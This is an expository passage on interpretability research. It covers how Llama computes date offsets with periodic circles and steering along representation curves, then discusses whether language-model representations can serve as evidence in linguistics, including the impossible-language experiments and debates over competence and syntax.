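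Alignment search can find directions that a model doesn't normally use, but that is a less likely explanation here because Feucht and colleagues learned the subspaces for dates and sums separately, and nothing in the training rewarded transfer between them.

### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Layer 18 does contain circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers. On a circle with period T, the number n is at

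(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

A circle with period T = 10 puts 14 at the same point as 4 and 24, so it encodes the last digit. A circle with T = 2 encodes only whether the number is even. Circles with longer periods separate numbers that share a last digit. Circles with shorter periods help to separate neighbours, because 14 and 15 are 18 degrees apart with period 20 but 180 degrees apart with period 2.

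Feucht and colleagues trained probes for such circles on plain sums, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes worked on dates. In "four months after March", the sum is 7 because March is month 3, and moving the hidden state to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many questions, such changes succeeded for all the tasks. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the changes largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January", so something else in the model also influences the answer.

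They also identified 28 neurons in the feed-forward step of layer 18 that write to the subspace for sums. A neuron here is a single number inside that step. The table shows how accuracy changed when they set the output of these neurons, or of all the others in the step, to zero. Offsets are within one cycle.

| Task | Unaltered | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
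| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons are only 0.2% of the neurons in that step, yet removing them does far more damage than removing all the rest. They fall into groups by period, and each group responds to the sum in a repeating pattern and writes to the circle with the same period. Two of them respond to whether the numbers are even or odd, and without them the model more often names the month before or after the correct one.

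Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward layers multiplies two readings of the hidden state. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. Products are exactly what adding two angles requires, since

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

So Llama does seem to calculate with circles, just not with the circles of twelve months or seven days that researchers had noticed first.

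### The weekdays' odd numbering

The account fits weekdays less well. When Feucht and colleagues copied results from weekday questions into sums, the answers were 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. Yet their changes to the circles worked best with Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this mismatch messy and don't claim to understand it.

The two numberings may be compatible. If Monday is 5, a sum of 12 is also Monday, one week later. For weekdays, the researchers changed only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, on which 12 is the same point as 2, Monday's number in the other numbering. The other days match in the same way. Saturday, for example, is 10 in one numbering and 0 in the other. This would explain why the numberings agree, but not why Monday should be 5.

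### Following the curve near the output

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that the shape of the hidden states matters a great deal for the model's answers. The team includes most of the researchers behind the addition study. They used the same model but looked at layer 28 of 32, where the model has already computed the answer.

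They averaged the hidden states of all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per weekday or month, and drew a smooth closed curve through these points in calendar order. They did the same with the model's output probabilities. When the right answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs form a loop too. To measure how far apart two outputs p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

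d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

Suppose one output gives Friday a probability of 0.64 and Saturday 0.36, and another reverses them. The square roots are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the distance between the outputs is 0.2. Identical outputs have a distance of 0, and outputs that share no possible answers have a distance of 1.

Besides the cycles of weekdays and months, they tested questions about letters and ages, which lie on open curves. The table shows how distances between hidden states correlate with distances along the curve of outputs.

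| Task | Distance along the curve of hidden states | Straight-line distance between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high correlations in the middle column are not very surprising, because the researchers put the points in order themselves. Along any curve with roughly even spacing, the distance between two points depends mainly on the number of steps between them, so two such curves through the same days will give a correlation near 1 whatever their shapes. As a baseline, the researchers could draw both curves through the days in the same shuffled order and see how far the correlation falls.

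### Moving along the curve and across it

More informative evidence comes from interventions in which Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the hidden state with 50 successive points on a path from one answer to another. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and words that weren't weekdays sometimes became more probable than any single day. Over the whole path, the straight line's outputs also strayed about three times as far from the curve of normal outputs as the curved path's did, by a measure based on the overlap between distributions (0.93 against 0.34 for weekdays, 1.09 against 0.36 for months).

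Part of this is expected, because the curve passes through the average hidden state for Tuesday, and a model given that state so close to its output will naturally answer "Tuesday". But the jumps suggest that the curve in layer 28 bends through more than two dimensions. On a flat circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is close to the centre but still lies in the direction between Tuesday and Wednesday. If only the angle mattered, as it mostly did in layer 5 of Mistral, those two days should still be the most probable at that point, yet they are skipped.

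Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They specified a path along the curve of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, the hidden states they found followed the original curve fairly well (R² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For months, the figures were 0.75 and 0.32. This is better evidence that the curve matters, because they chose the hidden states only for producing the right outputs.

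Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for numbers in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. As the mean changed from 300 to 700 with a standard deviation of 100, the hidden states traced a curve. Moving the hidden states halfway along the straight line between the ends shifted the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions far too spread out. An equal mixture of the two end distributions would also be too spread out, with a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Following the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

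### From August to February

The addition study and the steering study don't contradict each other, because they concern different stages of the same answer. For "six months after August", Llama-3.1-8B seems to proceed as follows:

| Place in the model | Contents |
|---|---|
| The word "August", from the early layers | August, on the circle of months |
| Last token, from layer 15 to the middle of layer 18 | The offset 6, then also August |
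| Last token, after layer 18 | The sum 14, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| Last token, from layers 22 to 25 | February, on the circle of months |
| Last token, layer 28 | A point on the curve that controls the probabilities of the months |

Feucht and colleagues explain how the model calculates the answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues explain how it expresses the answer as probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues say that they changed only outputs, and they leave changing the intermediate steps of a calculation to future work. The experiments by Engels and colleagues concern the top row. They used Mistral and the earlier Llama 3, so it is an assumption that Llama-3.1 reads "August" from its circle in the same way.

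It is also unknown whether other models add this way, or whether Llama does so for questions such as "four months before July", which Feucht and colleagues didn't test. The step from 14 to February is the least understood. The model can't be relying on a general ability to find remainders, because it does worse when asked directly for (6 + 8) mod 12 than when asked about months. Many of its wrong answers must arise in this step, since the sum in layer 18 is often right.

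## Whether embedding patterns can count as evidence in linguistics

When Llama calculates which month comes six months after August, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, but nobody would infer from this how people count months. Researchers more often present findings about grammatical number, syntax trees and filler-gap dependencies as relevant to linguistics. Whether they are relevant depends partly on what a linguistic theory is supposed to describe. Some linguists want to describe the relations between words in a language as people use it. Others, following Noam Chomsky, want to describe the knowledge in a speaker's mind, and a network's hidden states are at best indirect evidence about that knowledge.

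### Embeddings as a record of which words can replace each other

The most direct argument that embedding patterns are relevant to linguistics comes from structuralism, which Ferdinand de Saussure founded in the early twentieth century. In "I am teaching", the form "am" depends on the word "I". "Teaching" is also related to absent words that could take its place, such as "writing" or "dancing". Words that can fill the same position form a paradigm.

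Zellig Harris proposed a way to find such groups from texts alone. Only days of the week fit into "On …, the office is open", so they form a set. Because "Wednesday" and "Sunday" are both in that set, "university" and "library" count as having the same context in "The university is closed this Wednesday" and "The library is closed this Sunday", so they form a set too.

Mickus (2024), in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis*, argues that language models do much the same with probabilities:

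1. A paradigm consists of the words that compete for a position in a given context.
2. Training makes a model estimate p(t | c), the probability of word t in context c. Writers don't always choose the likeliest word, so a good estimate gives some probability to every word that fits.
3. A model's output for a context therefore describes a paradigm, although membership is now a matter of degree.

To test this, Mickus trained small networks to fill in missing words, using 20 million sentences from books and Wikipedia. One network had information about word order and another did not. The table shows how many of the ten most probable words could have the same part of speech as the original word.

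| Words chosen by | Books | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No model (entire vocabulary) | 47% | 47% |
| Word2vec | 72% | 72% |
| Network without word order | 72% | 69% |
| Network with word order | 82% | 80% |

Word order helps, as expected from the argument. But part of speech is a weak test of a paradigm, since "dog" and "justice" are both nouns yet are rarely alternatives for the same position.

Mickus draws a conclusion about probabilities and warns against equating them with the geometry of vectors. For unembedding vectors, however, the two are closely connected, because a word's score is the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state. Two words with identical vectors are equally probable in every context and so perfectly interchangeable. The closer two words' vectors are, the less their scores can differ for a given hidden state. A structuralist can therefore treat clusters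 of animal words or weekdays in this space as approximate paradigms. The argument doesn't extend to syntax trees, because these describe relations between words in the same sentence.

One objection is that a model describes only its training text. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that a model's task is to predict unseen text, so one that merely reproduced its training text would have failed. The training text is a sample of everything people could write in the language, so the model has to learn conventions that hold beyond the sample. But Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, rather than the structure of natural languages. This view is most convincing for chatbots, because their makers train them further on human ratings of answers. Mickus excludes such models, and doubts whether purely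 linguistic paradigms exist, because the training text also contains social biases.

### A theory of word meaning based on transformers

Philosophers disagree about how much context changes what words mean. If someone has painted a plant's brown leaves green, "The leaves are green" is true on some occasions and false on others. Contextualists think every sentence depends on context in this way. Semantic minimalists think each sentence has a literal meaning that is largely independent of context, although speakers often convey something else.

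Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that transformers combine elements of contextualism and minimalism. Attention can change the vector of any word, even if nothing about the word requires it, which fits contextualism. But each word starts with a fixed vector that has as many dimensions as the contextual one. Radical contextualists deny that stored word meanings have the right format to be part of a sentence's content, so on this point transformers are closer to minimalism.

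This requires the controversial assumption that transformers interpret sentences and that the contextual embeddings are the interpretation. Grindrod points out that a model could be useful even without this assumption, by showing that a certain kind of system is possible. For example, some minimalists have argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. A machine that worked as radical contextualists describe and could still hold a conversation would be evidence against the minimalists' argument.

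But the transformer's design guarantees both properties that Grindrod relies on. Each layer adds to the same vector, so the result has as many dimensions as the input whatever the words mean. Attention also changes the vector for "the" from one context to another, although few people would say that "the" has many meanings. A theory of meaning has to distinguish changes that affect interpretation from those that don't. To test for such an effect, researchers could swap the vector for "green" between a story about painted leaves and one about natural leaves, and see whether the model's answers about the plant change.

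### Models as theories, proofs and sources of hypotheses

According to Grindrod, Marco Baroni and Steven Piantadosi make the bolder claim that language models are linguistic theories that predict more than any other theory we have. A model makes a prediction about every sentence, but linguists also want to know which generalisations the predictions follow from. A list of weights doesn't provide these, and rotating the residual stream can give different weights with the same predictions. The theory would have to describe what such models have in common, and interpretability researchers are still trying to write that description.

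A more modest use of models is to test claims about what can be learned. Some linguists have argued that nobody could learn a grammar from example sentences without innate constraints. They often cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that, for many classes of languages, no learner is guaranteed to find the right grammar from correct examples alone. Millière notes that the proof's assumptions are unlikely to hold for children, and that models which learn grammar from text undermine the general claim that such learning is impossible. These models don't show that children learn in the same way. GPT-3 and GPT-4 learned from roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

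Models trained on less text give mixed results. Ethan Wilcox and colleagues found that about 90 million words were enough for models to learn filler-gap dependencies and most island constraints. Models trained on the speech addressed to one child in its first two years learned to distinguish nouns from verbs but struggled with subject-verb agreement. The kind of text also matters. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that models trained on 5 million words of speech to children preferred hierarchical rules more strongly than models trained on up to a billion words of more complex text.

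A model's success in learning a rule is generally more informative than its failure. A model that learns the rule without sight or conversation shows that a learner doesn't need them, whereas a model that fails may have failed because it lacked them. But this reasoning doesn't apply where the model has an advantage over human learners, such as far more text or nearly perfect memory for long passages.

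Researchers can also use models to form hypotheses about people, such as that "and" has a different meaning in islands. For this purpose the model need not resemble a child, because experiments with people will show whether the hypothesis is right. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald defended the wider use of models in linguistics in a 2025 article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. Their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), accepts that models are no argument against innate biases, but takes them as evidence that these biases needn't be specific to language or impose absolute limits.

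### Competence and performance

Chomsky told Millière that, in principle, models "can tell us nothing about language, language acquisition, human cognition, anything". The main argument for a view of this kind starts from Chomsky's distinction between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the grammar, and performance, which is what people actually say and write. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue also affect performance. Millière discusses a version by the philosopher Gabe Dupre, which runs roughly as follows:

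1. Linguistic theory aims to describe competence.
2. Performance differs substantially from competence.
3. Training rewards a model only for imitating performance.
4. We therefore have little reason to expect a model's inner workings to match human competence.

Even if researchers used interventions to work out exactly how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, people might do it differently. Dupre accepts that a model could happen to acquire human-like rules, and that models may still be relevant to how people acquire language.

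The second premise is the controversial one, because many linguists think that competence is much closer to what people say. Millière adds that linguists justify a large gap between competence and performance partly by claiming that nobody could learn competence from performance alone, and that the success of language models casts doubt on this claim. That weakens one reason for believing in the gap but does not show that the gap is small.

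The errors of models and people are also hard to compare fairly. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL did worse than chance on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". However, the people in their earlier experiment had received instructions, examples and feedback, and the model had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave a larger model, Chinchilla, a few examples first, it did better than the people, who had been near chance on the first difficult sentences they saw. It would be inconsistent to attribute such errors to performance in people but to missing competence in models.

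The distinction can also apply to models, since some of Pythia's agreement errors come from an interfering feature rather than a lack of information about the subject. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better model of people. GPT-2 small predicts human reading times better than GPT-3 does, although GPT-3 is better at predicting the next word.

### Can models learn languages that people can't?

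Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, these programs lack whatever constraints have shaped human languages. They cited a 2020 experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers showed that older recurrent networks could learn agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

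Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on GPT-2 small in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered an English corpus that resembles the language children encounter, and trained models from scratch on each version, with five random seeds per language. Each altered language had an English-like control.

| Altered language | Perplexity on unseen sentences |
|---|---|
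| Each sentence in a new random order | Highest |
| One fixed scrambled order for each sentence length | Second highest |
| Fixed scrambling within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Lower, especially with small windows |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd-numbered ones | Close to English |
| All or part of the sentence reversed | Fairly close to the control |
| Verb's number marker moved four tokens or words to the right | Very close to the control |

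The last kind of language is the most interesting because linguists widely agree that no human grammar counts words. In the control, the marker S shows that the verb is singular, as in "He clean S his bookshelf every day". In the version that counts words, this becomes "He clean his bookshelf every day S". Perplexity averages over the whole text, so it is a poor measure of how well a model predicts a single marker. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured surprisal at the marker, and it was lowest in the control throughout training. The models learned the counting rules less well, although counting tokens was easier for them than counting words.

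They also swapped hidden states between sentences with singular and plural subjects. In all three languages with markers, information about the subject's number stayed at the subject until about layer 3, then moved to the position just before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% success on this test by about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. So GPT-2 learns a rule that linguists consider impossible using much the same internal mechanism as it uses for a natural one. A separate probe for phrase structure also showed minimal differences among the models. A similar mechanism or probe result in a model of English is therefore weak evidence that the model's grammar is human-like.

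### Objections to the impossible-language experiments

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the impossible languages GPT-2 had trouble learning were random or more complex, so any theory would predict the difficulty. GPT-2 learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Bowers and Mitchell also point out that no learner can do well on every kind of data, so some failures are inevitable, but a single success with an impossible language shows that the model does not learn as people do.

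Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the control for the counting rules puts the marker next to the verb, so GPT-2 may just learn short-distance rules more easily. Linguists claim that people prefer rules based on phrases (constituents) to rules based on counting, even when both put the marker at a distance. A better control would place the marker after the object, as in "He clean his bookshelf S every day". The phrase-based and counting rules should also have the same average distance between verb and marker. If GPT-2 still learned the phrase-based rule faster, a general learner with no innate grammar would show the same preference as people. If it did not, the human preference might still come from some general property of people that GPT-2 lacks.

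*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that the ranking of the languages is arbitrary, because nothing explains why one language should be more impossible than another.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages with six kinds of alteration. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.89). It was easier than the version with neighbouring tokens swapped in eight of the nine languages, but easier than the version with the whole sentence reversed in only two. Perplexity also differed more between natural languages than between a language and its altered versions, so no perplexity threshold could separate possible from impossible languages.

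The count gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones, and most of the learning curves nearly coincided. In at least one language, even a fixed scrambling of whole sentences did not make learning harder. This could mean that GPT-2 had not learned to use word order much in either version. Comparing both versions with a randomly shuffled one would show whether it had, but Ziv and colleagues didn't include one. They acknowledge that their different tokeniser and training settings may explain why their results differ from Kallini and colleagues' results.

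Other results fall in between. *Anything Goes?* (2025) also compared several languages and found that models had some human-like biases but did not fully match human preferences. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that models learned natural and impossible languages differently.

Human learning is a less clear standard for models than the debate suggests. *You Can't Fight in Here!* cites a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Learning rules in a laboratory differs from acquiring a first language, but the result weakens Bowers and Mitchell's claim that one success in learning an impossible language is enough to rule out a model. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) reports that such experiments also used brain imaging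 to test whether a region associated with syntax responds differently to impossible rules. The corresponding test for models would be whether they handle possible and impossible rules with different components. In the one case that Kallini and colleagues examined, they apparently don't.

GPT-2 clearly had difficulty learning some of the shuffled languages, so models don't learn all languages equally well. But the experiments haven't established that its preferences match people's. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, consider both matches and mismatches useful. They propose redesigning models to better distinguish possible from impossible languages, for example by limiting memory to favour rules that apply over short distances. They also require a linking hypothesis, an explicit claim about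 which human property corresponds to which part of the model. Without one, we couldn't learn anything about human memory by limiting a model's attention.

### What "the model represents syntax" could mean

Even if models are relevant in principle, it is unclear what claims about their representations mean. In *Linguistic representations in large language models*, Buder-Gröndahl argues that such claims are trivially true on some readings and trivially false on others, and that a useful reading in between is harder to find than one might expect.

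The claim that a model represents syntax is almost empty if it only means that some function can compute the syntax tree from the model's hidden states, because the hidden states of text-generating transformers almost always identify the whole prompt. At the other extreme, the claim could mean that the model stores a tree of symbols with labelled links, as a traditional parser does. Nobody has built such trees into a transformer, and a vector of numbers is not a tree of symbols.

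Millière proposes a middle reading based on work by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A pattern of activity represents a feature if it meets three conditions:

- It carries information about the feature.
- The model uses this information to succeed at a task.
- The pattern can be wrong about the feature.

Probes test the first condition, and erasing the information tests the second. The third requires cases in which the model makes an error because the pattern has the wrong value. Giulianelli and colleagues provide some evidence of such errors by correcting an LSTM's states. Millière concludes that such interventions offer preliminary support for the claim that models represent syntactic features.

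That seems right for grammatical number, but meeting the conditions doesn't show whether a direction near the output represents a plural subject or an upcoming plural verb. Researchers could test this by altering the direction while keeping the verb fixed, then checking whether the model changes a later pronoun that refers to the subject, such as "it" or "they". For syntax trees, it is still unclear whether even the second condition is met.

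Another approach is to look for a systematic correspondence between the relations among a model's states and the relations among the things they represent. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines what it would take for such a correspondence to give a model's states content about the world beyond language. GPT-2's states for the months form a circle, which is a clear example of such a correspondence, but GPT-2 can't answer questions about dates. Evidence of a correspondence therefore needs to be combined with evidence that the model uses it.

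*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Roughly, someone tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state explains their behaviour in all the cases the rule covers. This standard is demanding but testable. The three attention heads that carry information about fillers in seven constructions come fairly close to meeting it, whereas a separate mechanism for each construction would not.

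### Results that could favour one theory over another

Most probes cannot show which theory of grammar is correct, because researchers train them on labels that already assume one. For example, two analyses of "The cat has slept" differ in whether "slept" or "has" is the top word of the sentence's tree. A simple rule converts one tree into the other by swapping these words, so a hidden state that determines one tree also determines the other.

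Methods without labels avoid this problem. Perturbed masking, for example, hides one word from BERT and measures how much BERT's vector for that word changes when a second word is hidden too. It then builds a tree by linking words that strongly affect each other. *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) compared such trees with Universal Dependencies. The trees differed from Universal Dependencies in several major ways that don't correspond to any known linguistic analysis. They may only reflect how well words predict each other, which is a different relation from grammatical dependence. The result also leaves open whether human grammar is the right comparison for BERT.

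An experiment can favour one theory over another only if the two predict different behaviour. Suppose that under one theory, questions and topicalised sentences such as "The bird, she saw" follow a single rule for gaps, while under another, learners acquire each construction separately. Researchers could remove all topicalised sentences from the training text, train a model, and learn a direction that controls gaps in questions. If that direction also controlled gaps in topicalised sentences, this would favour the single rule. If it did not, but a direction learned in the same way from a model trained on the full text did, this would favour separate learning. The test sentences would need new vocabulary and few word sequences in common with questions, because otherwise surface similarity could explain a success.

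This would still show only how a transformer learns. To apply the result to people, both theories would also have to predict something about speakers. For example, the single-rule theory implies that hearing a question should make a topicalised sentence easier to process, even when the two share no content words. The other theory gives no reason to expect this.
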